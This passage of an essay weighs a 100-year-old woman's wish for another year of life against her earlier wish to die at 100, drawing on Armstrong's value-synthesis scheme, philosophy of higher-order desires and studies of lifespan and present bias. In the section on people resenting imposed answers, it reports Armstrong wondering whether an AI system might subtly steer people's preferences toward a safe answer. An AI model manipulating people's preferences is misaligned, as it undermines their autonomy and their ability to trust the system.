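Suppose that at 100 the woman's wish for another year has a weight of 0.6. She still feels her lifelong wish to die by a hundred, and it has a weight of 0.4. If nothing else counts, she renews the treatment. But she also has a meta-preference of weight w against letting fear decide, with an endorsement of −0.6 for the wish for another year. The adjusted weight of that wish is

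0.6 − 0.6w

The long-term preference wins once this falls below 0.4, which happens when w exceeds 1/3. Her view that she ought to be braver therefore changes the outcome only if it is a firm conviction rather than a passing thought.

The threshold also depends on which values can affect which others. In the 2018 version, any value can endorse any other, so their endorsements could run in a circle. To prevent this, Armstrong puts the values in an order, lets each one affect only those that come after it, and averages the results over every possible order. The woman's meta-preference comes before her wish for another year in only half of the orders, so on average it lowers the wish's weight by 0.3w, and w has to exceed 2/3. In the 2019 version, each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it, which gives the threshold of 1/3.

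| Weight of the meta-preference (w) | Wish for another year, 2019 version | Wish for another year, 2018 version | Wish to die by a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

If her meta-preference has a weight of 0.5, she dies at 100 under the 2019 version and lives under the 2018 version. Armstrong acknowledges that his construction involves many such choices and hopes they won't matter much. With bacon they probably won't, since a slightly different weighting means eating slightly more or less bacon. He also thinks people's preferences are rarely so opposed that no compromise is possible, and suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. But the woman either renews the treatment or doesn't, so a small change in the arithmetic can reverse the outcome.

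These figures also measure a wish and the person's attitude to that wish on the same scale. Armstrong suggests basing their relative weights on trade-offs the person herself recognises. If she is terrified of flying but has often made herself fly because she hates giving in to fear, we know something about how her fear compares with her hatred of giving in to it. It is less clear that the same weights apply when the choice is between life and death.

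### Why a higher-order desire should have more authority

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. He argued that if second-order desires are only desires, adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The unwilling addict has a craving, a desire to abstain, and a second-order desire for the desire to abstain to win. That makes two against one, but it doesn't explain why the two represent what he really wants. He could even be a wanton about his second-order desires, if he had several and did not care which prevailed.

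Watson himself thought that people value some things and merely want others. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in it. Watson thought that people deciding what to do usually ask what is worth doing, and seldom ask which of their desires they would like to act on. Their attitudes to their desires then follow from the answer. An addict may want to resist his craving because he thinks the drug is ruining his life. If Watson is right, the woman should ask whether a year past 100 would be worth having, and her meta-preference matters mainly as evidence of whether she thinks it would be.

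Armstrong can accept much of this, because his scheme weighs meta-preferences alongside other preferences and gives them no special authority. But it may then count the woman's long-term wish twice. Suppose she disapproves of wanting another year only because she wants to die by a hundred. Her wish to die by then already has a weight of 0.4, and through the meta-preference it also lowers the weight of her wish for another year. Armstrong suspects that anyone with a view on the correct method for resolving conflicts similarly holds it mostly to benefit some particular ordinary value. To rule out double counting, we would have to know whether the woman would still distrust her fear of death if she had no opinion about how long to live.

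### Whether the levels ever end

Frankfurt recognised that a person's desires can in principle have any number of levels. She can ask whether she wants to have her second-order desire, and then whether she wants to want that. In his 1971 essay, he said that she ends the series by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. Watson thought this was arbitrary, and that if the decisive commitment is what matters, the levels are unnecessary. Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same total twice can reasonably stop, because she expects any further check to agree. On this view, a person can stop questioning her desires once she is confident that more thought wouldn't change her mind.

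A reader of *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggested letting the levels continue forever. Values at each level would endorse only those one level down, and the system would calculate where the weights of ordinary preferences end up as it adds levels. The reader conceded that the weights might never settle. Suppose the woman distrusts her wish for another year, distrusts that distrust, and so on, with each attitude completely cancelling the one below it. One level of distrust removes the wish, a second restores it, and a third removes it again.

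But if each attitude cancels only half of the one below it, the weights settle. The original distrust has a weight of 1 on its own, then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 as we add levels above it, approaching two-thirds. An endless series is harmless here because each new level changes that weight less than the last one did.

People may not have enough levels of preference for a regress to arise. When someone asked Armstrong's readers why we can't keep appealing to higher-order preferences, one commenter replied that most humans have two levels at most. Others disagreed, saying they could keep asking themselves "why" through many layers. The commenter then clarified that the claim was about articulated preferences that explain the ones below. If the commenter is right, the regress is less of a problem, but there are also few higher levels to appeal to. The woman might want to be brave in the face of death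 and also want to be someone who never gives up on life, and she may have no third-order preference to decide between them. Many people's second-order preferences are also unformed.

### Meta-preferences that people have barely considered

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI, worried that Armstrong's scheme would lock in people's values before anyone knew how to answer philosophical questions reliably. Dai thought many people have terrible meta-preferences. Even when meta-preferences are not terrible, people who have different ones will probably end up with different values, and these cannot all be right if some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. Dai would be less concerned about applying the scheme to a philosopher such as William MacAskill.

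The worry about unconsidered meta-preferences applies to the woman whether or not there are such truths. Suppose she has always believed that people should stick to their plans, but has never asked herself whether this includes a plan to die. The belief could have enough weight to decide the matter. If her doctor lets the treatment lapse because of it, she will never discover that she would have made an exception if she had thought about it for an evening.

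*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a critique of the 2019 version, makes a related complaint. It argues that the method would work very well if people were reliable judges of how to combine their preferences, but that implementing what they say about this would often be disastrous.

Armstrong told Dai that when people have terrible meta-preferences, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This could protect someone from her own bad principles, but somebody has to judge that they are bad. Letting meta-preferences decide was attractive because it seemed to avoid such judgements by outsiders.

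He gives a better reply in *Conditional meta-preferences*, where he says he generally thinks of meta-preferences as conditional. For example, people want to accept a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. The woman's belief in sticking to plans may likewise be conditional on her still holding it after thinking about this case. If so, a doctor who wants to follow her meta-preferences should first ask her to think about the case.

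But the scheme leaves little room for slow reflection. In the 2019 version, Armstrong accepts conditional preferences only if a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, could satisfy the condition. He notes that a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would defeat this safeguard. But Dai is worried about questions that may take people a long time to answer. One commenter imagined becoming convinced that there are moral truths after hundreds of years of discussion with other philosophically minded people, and asked whether the scheme could include a wish to follow those truths in that case. Armstrong said that it easily could, but that the wish would not dominate, because he wants an accurate synthesis of the person's current preferences. It is hard to see how a condition that takes centuries to satisfy could be met by a short stream of information.

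Armstrong also expects people's values to stop changing soon whatever we do, as people gain the ability to modify themselves. He would rather start with an adequate set of values than let values drift until they happen to settle. This answers Dai only if Armstrong's forecast is right and there is no time for people to think first.

### Preferences about the answer itself

Some preferences can affect their own weight. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so it could reinforce itself if it led the system to favour simple preferences. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself. Armstrong stops a value from endorsing itself directly by setting its self-endorsement to zero, and he breaks longer circles of endorsement by putting the values in order. He admits that this leaves some self-referring preferences unresolved.

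Some people also object to compromise itself. Armstrong mentions supporters of total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Some of them strongly prefer following the theory completely to following a mixture of 99.99 per cent total utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent something else. But a weighted sum of all their values will usually produce a mixture.

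A more common difficulty, which Armstrong discusses under the heading "You're not the boss of me!", is that people dislike being told what they want. If a machine told the woman that, all things considered, she preferred to let her treatment lapse, she might renew it out of defiance. Armstrong is not sure how serious the problem is. He suggests that the system may as well ignore her objection if she would object equally to any answer, but if she would object to some answers more than others, it can weigh her objection along with her other preferences.

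But she may object to the way the system reached the answer, and might accept the same conclusion if she had come to it herself. In 2019, Armstrong described people as objecting less to the outcome than to someone imposing it on them. He suggested involving them in constructing the answer so that they would accept it more willingly. He also wondered whether an AI system might subtly manipulate their preferences towards an answer that we are confident is safe. A reader replied that if people found out, they might trust the system less and rebel even more. If the woman cares most about making the decision herself, her doctor can ask her and do what she says, without calculating anything.

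### An adequate answer instead of an elegant one

Armstrong asks only that his method produce an adequate result, because he thinks a person has no true, consistent ranking to discover and the system has to construct one. The result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value or meta-value must strongly influence it unless her other values strongly conflict with that one. He distrusts elegant solutions because they tend to ignore much of what people care about. For example, a theory on which only pleasure matters gives a complete answer, but most people value other things too.

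This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the scheme is full of arbitrary choices. The scheme even lets the person change some of those choices, since her meta-preferences can include views about the method. If she agrees with Frankfurt, the system can give her second-order desires more influence. It still needs some way to combine her views about the method, and for that Armstrong uses his own default.

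Adequacy is less helpful when there are only two options. In the case where the 2018 and 2019 versions disagree, the woman's meta-preference has a substantial influence in both, so we would have to choose by asking whether either outcome is disastrous. By her values at 100, dying when she wants to live might be a disaster, while living one year longer than she had planned might only be regrettable. Only renewal would then be adequate. But the same could be true on each later birthday, so a helper who avoided a disaster every year could still keep her alive until 110.

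### Which period the preferences come from

Armstrong wants the system to capture a person's preferences at or around a particular time, but he admits it is unclear how long that period should be. A short period may make the result depend too much on momentary urges, while a long one may allow her values to drift or give other people more opportunity to manipulate them.

Suppose that in the year before her hundredth birthday, the woman's wish to reach 101 has a weight of 0.2 for eleven months and 0.6 in the last month. Her wish to die by a hundred stays at 0.4 throughout, and she has no relevant meta-preference. The wish to reach 101 wins by 0.6 to 0.4 if we count only the last month, but loses if we average over the whole year, because its average weight is only about 0.23. The longer period may be fairer because it gives less weight to a sudden fear. But it also gives more weight to the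 earlier months, when she may not yet have thought seriously about death, and when a nephew who expects to inherit her house may have been telling her that old people should make way for the young.

Consulting a person's preferences about her own preferences won't necessarily resolve the conflict, because they can change too. At 40 she may want to be someone who keeps to her plans, and at 100 she may want to be someone who can change her mind. If each of these supports the ordinary preference she has at the same age, her younger and older selves disagree at both levels. She might have a further preference about which period should count, but this could also change, so her doctor would have to decide when to ask.

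## Whether one of the conflicting preferences is a mistake

Before weighing the woman's preferences against each other, her doctor could ask whether one of them rests on a mistake. Suppose that at 40 she wanted to die by 100 only because she believed that everyone of that age is bedridden, but she reaches 100 in good health and asks for another year. Nobody has to choose between her earlier and later preferences, because at 40 she would also have wanted the extra year if she had known she would be healthy. The conflict also largely disappears if the later preference is the mistaken one, for example if she renews the treatment only because a nurse has wrongly told her that stopping it is painful.

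People disagree about which preference is mistaken, if either is. Some think that a person who says she doesn't want to live past 100 doesn't mean it. Others think she means it, but only because she assumes she will be frail. Economists who study self-control more often suspect that the later choice is the mistake, because they see it as a lapse. Or she may have sincerely wanted to die by 100 and now sincerely want to go on living. Researchers have evidence on all of these possibilities, but they have rarely followed the same people long enough to observe both preferences.

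### Whether people mean it when they name an age

One reader of Armstrong's post argued that statements about preferences are not preferences, and that most people who say they don't want to live past 100 are saying something false. A man of 40 loses nothing by saying he would rather be dead than 100, and he won't have to act on it for sixty years.

Another reader suggested looking at what people do. If a man says he won't bother to exercise because he doesn't want to live past 100, and he then doesn't exercise, it makes little sense to tell him that he secretly wants a longer life. But exercising is only weak evidence that a man wants to live past 100, since he may simply want to be healthy until he is 99.

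People's answers do seem to be connected with how long they live. The paper *How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes an earlier study that followed people over time and found a higher risk of death among those who wanted shorter lives. This is some evidence against the "mere talk" diagnosis, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on the wish, since illness could both make people want a shorter life and cause them to die sooner.

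*Preferred life expectancy and the association with hypothetical adverse life scenarios* (Skirbekk, Langballe and Strand, 2021) reports interviews with 825 people aged 60 and over in the Norwegian county of Oppland. The interviewers asked, "If you could choose freely, until what age would you wish to live?" The average answer was 91.4 years, with no significant difference between men and women. After adjustment for age and sex, people with chronic pain answered about 1.3 years lower on average than people without it. We would not expect that difference if people were picking numbers at random.

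Even a sincere answer may not express a firm upper limit. Skirbekk and colleagues note that in earlier studies many people named an age close to how long they expected to live. Someone who says "about 90" may mean that 90 years sounds like a good long life, and have no objection to 95. If Armstrong's person meant something like this at 40, her wish for another year at 100 does not contradict it. The Norwegian interviewers did not ask how people would feel about living beyond the age they named, so we can't tell from their results how many meant it as a limit.

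### Whether the wish assumes frailty

If people are reluctant to live to a very old age because they picture frailty, they should want longer lives when asked to imagine staying healthy. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 people whether they would like to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When respondents imagined staying young only in mind or only in body, most (65.3 per cent) chose 85. When they imagined staying young in both, 797 of the 1,000 chose 120 or more, and just over half of those chose to live indefinitely. Seventy per cent of the people who had chosen 85 in one of the first two cases changed their answer.

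This supports the view that many people who reject a very long life are really rejecting a long decline. But the effect was much smaller when Donner and colleagues put a similar question to 1,500 people through Google Surveys. In that group, 74.4 per cent wanted to live to 120 or longer with guaranteed health, and 57.4 per cent wanted to even without the guarantee. The main survey also offered nothing between 85 and 120, so a person who wanted to die at about 100 could not say so. And respondents were imagining lasting youth, whereas a woman who is in good health for a 100-year-old is still 100. (One of the authors worked for a foundation that promotes longer healthy lives, and the paper argues for more spending on research into ageing.)

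About a fifth of the people in the main survey chose 85 even when they could have stayed young in mind and body. Frailty can't explain their answer unless they doubted that they would stay young. One of Armstrong's readers reported having come across perhaps ten people of about 80 who were healthy, clever and happy, and felt they had basically lived long enough. For people like these, the long-term preference remains even after the assumption of frailty is corrected.

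Most others seem to hold a conditional preference. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* notes that people regularly want to reach a very old age only if they are in good health, and that many would choose a shorter life in good health over a longer one in poor health. If the woman's wish at 40 depended on her health in this way, her doctor can give her the treatment at 100 without overruling that wish, provided that she is well. If she is very ill, her earlier wish applies and still conflicts with her present one.

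The condition may depend on a mistake about what illness is like. Skirbekk and colleagues asked people whether various misfortunes would make them want a shorter life, and recorded which people already had some of these problems or similar ones. The table compares the two sets of answers. The last column gives the difference in preferred lifespan between people with and without the problem, adjusted for age and sex.

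| Imagined misfortune | Would want a shorter life | People who already had a similar problem | Difference in their preferred age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 89% | Probable cognitive impairment | 0.8 years lower (not significant) |
| Chronic pain | 85% | Chronic back or joint pain | 1.3 years lower |
| Loneliness | 66% | Often or occasionally lonely | 1.0 year lower (not significant) |
| Death of spouse | 62% | Widowed | 0.4 years higher (not significant) |

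Large majorities expected these misfortunes to make them want a shorter life, but people who had experienced something similar wanted to live almost as long as everyone else. This suggests that people may overestimate how much a misfortune will weaken their wish to live. If so, a wish to die early that depends on imagined suffering is poor evidence of what the person will want or how bad her life will be.

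But the comparison is rough. "Somewhat shorter" could mean only a year or two. A person imagining chronic pain may think of something far worse than a stiff back, and a low score on a short cognitive test is very different from advanced dementia. Only 14 per cent of those invited are in the analysis, and the people suffering most may have declined to take part. A mistake about suffering also would not undermine every such wish, because a person may object to living with dementia for other reasons, as Dworkin supposed Margo did.

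### Whether people want more time as the end approaches

Armstrong's example assumes that the woman will want another year whenever she is asked. The Norwegian answers rose with age, but more slowly than age itself. People aged 60 to 64 wanted to live to 90.2 on average, and people aged 85 and over wanted to live to 96.2. The oldest group was about 27 years older than the youngest, but its average answer was only 6 years higher. If people wanted the same number of extra years at every age, it would have been about 27 years higher.

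Some of the increase would occur even if nobody changed her mind. A woman of 88 can no longer choose to die at 85, and people who wanted short lives may have died before anybody could interview them. Skirbekk and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they cannot tell whether anyone raised the age she wanted to reach as she approached it. Their figures are equally compatible with Armstrong's example and with lifelong preferences that differ from person to person.

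Centenarians are in the situation closest to the woman's, and they don't all want what she wants. In *To Live or Die*, Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) analysed interviews with 121 Portuguese people aged 100 or more. The interviewers asked participants what age they would like to reach and whether they longed for death. Of the centenarians, 31.4 per cent wanted to live longer, 30.6 per cent did not, and 38 per cent took no clear position. Most of the undecided group said the matter was in God's hands.

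Several of those who wanted more time had a limited goal. One wanted to see a grandson graduate, and another hoped to live to at least 103. A third person wanted one more year, but only if they would not be a burden or confined to bed. These wishes don't look like lapses, since the speakers gave reasons for them and some set conditions. Some who did not want to live longer spoke of long nights, of being useless, and of going out for coffee and recognising nobody. People were more likely to want more time if they valued their lives, considered themselves healthy, had someone to confide in and were less often in pain.

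The study somewhat supports treating the wish at 100 as a considered preference. It also suggests that someone who dreaded being 100 might have been right, because nearly a third of the group did not want to go on living. But Araújo and colleagues did not know what these people had wanted at 40. They also had to leave out centenarians with severe cognitive impairment, and younger people may be thinking of such lives when they say they don't want to live that long.

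A much older study suggests that people value small amounts of extra life more when they are ill. In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) asked patients with cancer, and a matched group without it, how much benefit would make chemotherapy worthwhile. Of the patients, 42.1 per cent would accept an intensive treatment for the smallest gain in life on the questionnaire, compared with 10.0 per cent of the control group.

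In defense of the short-term preference, one can argue that healthy people don't appreciate how precious a little more time is when little is left. Those who favor the long-term preference can reply that the patients were frightened or hoped for more than the treatment could give. The figures fit both explanations. Slevin and colleagues also compared two separate groups of people, so the difference doesn't prove that any individual changed her mind when she fell ill. The study does show that a healthy person's refusal is a poor guide to what a patient will accept, whichever of them is right.

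### How stable end-of-life preferences are

Two reviews of studies that tracked the same patients' end-of-life preferences over time seem to contradict each other. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that in 17 of 24 studies, more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of them, at least half of the patients changed their preferences or goals during the study, on matters such as resuscitation, where to die, and whether to aim for a longer life or a more comfortable one.

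The reviews disagree partly because researchers interviewed patients more often in some studies than in others. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews relied on studies with only two interviews a short time apart. They counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and among the better studies, the share of unstable patients rose by about seven percentage points with each extra interview. They take this as a sign that preferences are highly changeable.

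But random errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose that every patient has a settled preference, but in any interview has a one in ten chance of giving the opposite answer because she is tired or has misunderstood the question. With two interviews, 18 per cent of patients would seem to change their minds. With seven, the most in any of the studies, 52 per cent would. That is also a rise of about seven points per interview.

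Errors probably don't explain all the changes, because some followed events in the patients' lives. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Those who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards preferring comfort over living longer. In one of the studies, patients with heart failure who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change towards aggressive treatment. This is the clearest example of a possible mistake in the later preference. If a patient asks for intensive care because she wrongly thinks it will cure her, her doctor has a reason to correct the belief before following either wish.

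Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients to decide when the time comes instead of relying on their earlier written instructions. This is sensible if patients learn something relevant in the meantime. If their answers merely fluctuate, the latest one is not obviously more accurate than the one before. Murali and colleagues mention a study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every twelve hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. Such a patient may have no settled wish for her doctor to discover.

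None of this research tests a conflict quite like Armstrong's. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of research on the last year of life, found that most studies measured preferences about specific treatments. A person can change her mind about a ventilator without changing her mind about how long she wants to live. All but one of the studies gave people a list of options to rate, and most of the participants were white and lived at home in North America or Europe.

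### Whether the later choice is a lapse

Diagnosing a lapse depends largely on present bias (a β below 1), which many early experiments looked for by offering people money on different dates. But people can borrow or save money, so they need not enjoy a payment on the day they receive it. Work is different because people experience the boredom of a dull task while they are doing it.

In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had students divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose the division in advance and again on the first date, when the work was about to begin, and they tended to put off more of it the second time. In a companion study with money, their choices were almost consistent over time. The estimates of β, which equals 1 when choices are fully consistent over time, were roughly 0.9 for work and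 0.97 for money.

This is good evidence that some people reverse their plans when an unpleasant task becomes immediate, and it gives some support to defenders of the long-term preference. The size of the effect also matters, because in the lifespan model the woman renews her treatment only if β is below 0.4. With β at 0.9, another year would be worth −3 + 0.9 × −5 = −7.5 to her, compared with −5 for dying now, so she would let the treatment lapse.

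A β of 0.9 could still produce the same pattern if the extra years were only slightly bad, say −0.4 each instead of −3. One more year is then worth −0.4 − 4.5 = −4.9, just better than death now at −5, while two more are worth about −5.3. She would again want one year and reject two, and if she were naive she would keep renewing. But ten such years would total only −4 by the long-run criterion, compared with −30 in the original example. If laboratory measurements apply to her at all, present bias could lead her into a series of slightly bad years, but hardly into terrible ones. A woman who badly wants to live through a year that everyone else thinks would be terrible probably has some reason other than present bias.

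They may not apply, since half an hour of transcription is very unlike the approach of death. Estimates of β also vary a great deal between experiments. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that all had participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. On average, people were present-biased. The type of reward, money or something else, explained more of the variation than any other factor, but the difference between the two types shrank once Imai and colleagues corrected for a modest tendency to report results that show present bias.

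Other experiments may underestimate present bias, because researchers often ask participants for several decisions and then carry out one at random. A student who assigns herself work for today can't be sure that she will have to do it. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, both two days ahead and when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a decision was certain to take effect, which fits Halevy's suggestion about certainty. If the result holds for larger decisions, the woman may feel a stronger pull than the students did, because on her birthday she knows that her answer will take effect.

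Some apparent present bias may have nothing to do with time. In *Complexity and Time* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea gave people ordinary choices about delayed payments. They also gave them problems with the same arithmetic but no delay, in which an immediate payment shrank by a fixed percentage several times. People made the same kinds of errors in both, and those who made larger errors in the arithmetic also seemed more impatient. When a calculation is hard, people tend to respond too little to each additional step, so their answers look very impatient over short delays and oddly patient over long ones.

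These results support the view that conflicts over time often involve mistakes, but the mistakes are in calculation and needn't come from temptation. A commitment might help someone who gives in to temptation, but someone who has misjudged a sum needs to see it worked out. If the woman has failed to notice how ten renewals add up, her doctor can show her. The criticism applies less directly to students who put off work when the day arrived, since they faced much the same calculation then as they had earlier.

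### Why a measured bias does not settle which preference counts

Suppose that economists could measure present bias perfectly. They would still have to decide whether it is a mistake. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026), the question is what brain measurements could add to welfare economics. Zhu uses a model in which a person acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility:

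utility acted on = λ·u(long) + (1 − λ)·u(short)

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on long-run utility, and 1 − λ is the weight on short-run utility. The sight or smell of something tempting can lower λ. Suppose that smoking a cigarette has a long-run utility of −2 and a short-run utility of 5. At breakfast λ is 0.9, so the cigarette is worth −1.8 + 0.5 = −1.3 to the smoker, and she refuses it. At lunch someone lights up beside her and λ falls to 0.3. The cigarette is now worth −0.6 + 3.5 = 2.9, so she smokes it.

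Two economists could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether she made a mistake at lunch. One might count only long-run utility as her welfare, while the other also counts the pleasure she felt. Zhu argues that brain data could help show which model of her decision is correct, but that no measurement can determine which standard of welfare to use.

Someone who learns that her wish rested on a false belief will usually give the wish up. But telling a smoker that her present-bias parameter, β, is 0.9 tells her nothing about cigarettes, and she may want one just as much. To call her craving a mistake, we need a further argument, such as Sidgwick's claim that mere nearness in time is no reason to prefer something. Someone who agrees with Parfit's reply to Sidgwick can accept all the evidence for present bias and still deny that it reveals an error.

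### Whether people side with their earlier selves

Economists have tried to avoid this problem by looking at which preference people themselves support. If someone chooses to restrict her later options, she seems to be siding with her long-term preference. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, students could increase the chance that their earlier division of the work would be the one that counted. More than half did so when it was free, and students who showed more present bias in their work were more likely to do so. This suggests that many of them knew about the bias and wanted protection from it. But hardly any would pay even a small amount for it, so they can't have wanted it much.

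*Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, gives a reason for more caution. The researchers offered about 1,250 gym members a choice between an unconditional payment and the same payment on condition that they visited at least a certain number of times. Taking the condition could only cost them money, so it made sense only as a way of making themselves exercise. Many people accepted it, and they went to the gym more often as a result. But the researchers also offered payments conditional on making *fewer* than a certain number of visits, and about half of those who had accepted a contract to go more also accepted a contract to go less.

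It is hard to see how one person could have a self-control problem that both contracts would solve. Carrera and colleagues think many people were unsure what the contracts were worth to them and chose partly at random. Accepting a contract had little connection with the study's measures of present bias, and demand fell when people received information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency. The study's estimates imply that offering the contracts made people worse off overall.

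The result means that accepting a restriction is weak evidence of siding with one's earlier self, especially if nobody has offered a restriction in the opposite direction. If the woman signs a refusal of treatment at 40, we might learn more by asking whether she would also have signed a promise to accept it. Some people may still want to bind themselves, and those who pay for an alcohol clinic, or ask for a self-binding directive after several episodes of illness, have much stronger evidence about their own behaviour than someone with a new gym contract.

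People also use regret to judge which preference was mistaken, and over long periods it often favours the short-term one. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), the marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan asked people about times they had chosen between work and pleasure. For recent choices, those who had chosen pleasure tended to have stronger regrets, but for choices made years ago, those who had chosen work did. Kivetz and Keinan's explanation is that guilt fades while the feeling of having missed out on life grows. In a later study, they asked students and former students about their winter breaks from university. Students thinking about a recent break wished they had studied or earned more, whereas people looking back forty years wished they had travelled and enjoyed themselves.

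This is a problem for the view that distance reveals what a person really wants. Someone planning next year's holiday and someone remembering one from forty years ago are both far from the temptation, yet the first may resolve to work through the holiday and the second may wish she hadn't. It also conflicts with Caliendo and Findley's model of saving, in which later selves wish they had shown more restraint. Their model assumes that people judge the past by how good each period was, but real people may judge it by what makes a good story.

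Hindsight can mislead people too. A man of 60 who wishes he had spent a winter in Spain instead of studying no longer feels his worry about exams, and he may take for granted the career that studying made possible. Kivetz and Keinan studied missed pleasures, and people who became addicted or ran out of money in old age might look back differently. Regret changes over time, as desire does, so we would need a reason to trust it more at one time than at another.

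## Why preferences about preferences are often unformed and change with framing

If neither of the woman's wishes rests on a clear mistake, her doctor can go back to asking which one she would rather act on, but this only helps if she has an answer. Many people have never considered whether they would rather keep to a plan or be free to change their minds, and what they say on the spot may depend on how the doctor words the question.

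### Contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable values

Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, describes four ways people's values can be hard to define. A person's values are contradictory if she has firm opinions that conflict, such as enjoying food and wanting to be thin. They are underdefined if she has no strong opinion and her answers would vary widely with how a question is phrased. They are changeable because they shift, often predictably, with social pressure, a new role in life or new information, including from fiction. They are manipulable because a capable person, or perhaps an advanced AI system, can steer them in a particular direction.

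An unformed preference is underdefined, which is different from indifference. Someone with an unformed preference between tea and coffee may strongly want tea after hearing a waiter describe them one way, but would have wanted coffee just as strongly after a different description. Someone who is indifferent would have no preference after either description.

Armstrong sees no clear line between underdefined and contradictory values, because weak opinions that conflict become a contradiction as they get firmer. The woman of 100 may have both kinds. Her wishes about the coming year are firm, but she may have only a vague idea of which should take priority.

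*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives an example of an underdefined value. Armstrong imagines offering liposuction that would cost him nothing to a man who likes bacon and wants to be slim. The man could then eat all the bacon he wanted and stay slim, but he might object to the operation, which he has never thought about. He will be against it if the first description he hears begins "lazy people can cheat by...", and in favour if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...".

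Neither opening tells him anything about the operation. "Lazy" appeals to a wish not to be someone who takes the easy way out, and "efficient" appeals to a wish to be someone who doesn't waste effort. He may have both meta-preferences without ever having compared them. A doctor could unintentionally influence the woman in the same way by saying that some patients "cling on" with the treatment or that some "keep fighting" with it.

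Armstrong suggests giving such a value the average weight it would have across possible futures in which the man forms an opinion without undue influence. Suppose that in half of these futures he has an objection of weight 0.8, and in the other half he has none. The average is 0.4, but he doesn't hold an objection of that strength in any of them. Armstrong recognises that the man will live in only one of these futures, and may want the system to agree with the opinion he has there.

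A reader of Armstrong's definitions doubted that "messy values" was the right diagnosis, and blamed people's inability to predict and evaluate consequences. He thought he would be surer whether he preferred A or B, and harder to manipulate, if he could live for a while with each choice. This explanation is plausible for someone who cares more about food than about his weight until he gets fat and has health problems, but less so for someone considering liposuction, who could know exactly what the operation and its results would be like and still be unsure whether it was cheating.

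### How people assemble an answer

According to the constructed-preference view, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic pioneered and John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed, people often have no ready-made preference to look up when asked a question. They think of some considerations, weigh them and produce an answer. The question's wording matters because it affects which considerations they think of and how much weight each one gets.

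In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered students pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a modest prize, and the other had a lower chance of a larger prize. Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when naming a price but focus more on the chance of winning when choosing.

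Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, defends a similar view in economics. He says that at a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, happy about a professional success and irritated by a mosquito bite, with no overall sense of how well he is doing. He combines these feelings only when he has to make a choice or answer a question about his well-being. He therefore regards "true preferences" as a fiction, though one that may be useful in models of behaviour.

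A simple way to write this down is

answer = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + w₃·v₃ + …

where each v is how strongly a consideration counts for or against something, and each w is how much attention it gets at the time. Suppose the doctor asks the woman whether she wants to be guided by her wish for another year. She thinks of her love for her family (+3), her openness to new experiences (+2), her dislike of giving in to fear (−3) and her dislike of breaking resolutions (−1). If each has a w of 1, the total is +1, so she says yes. If the doctor has just mentioned fear and she gives that consideration twice the attention, the total is −2 and she says no. She cares about the same things to the same degree in both cases.

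A constructed answer can still be stable. Almost anyone asked whether she wants to burn her hand will say no, however the question is worded, because every consideration favors that answer. Bernheim adds that people may save effort by adopting a rule of thumb, such as always choosing apples over pears, and that anyone following it will seem to be consulting a settled preference. The woman's belief in sticking to plans may be such a rule, and it could make her answers consistent even though she has never thought it through.

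Bernheim also gives an example of how one word can shift the weights. A woman at a party might choose wine while acknowledging that soda would give her more satisfaction. Refusing the wine would take willpower, and if her parents told her as a child that she must feel very satisfied whenever she finished something difficult, the word "satisfaction" may make her think mostly of that feeling. This is a particular problem for meta-preferences because people tend to describe them in words with similar associations, such as "brave", "stubborn", "disciplined" and "free".

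The same woman might say that she wishes she could stop drinking so much. Bernheim takes this to mean that she would choose soda if she could commit herself in advance. If he is right, her meta-preference is evidence of another choice she would make in different circumstances, and it has no special authority over the choice she makes at the party.

### Whether people discover their preferences with practice

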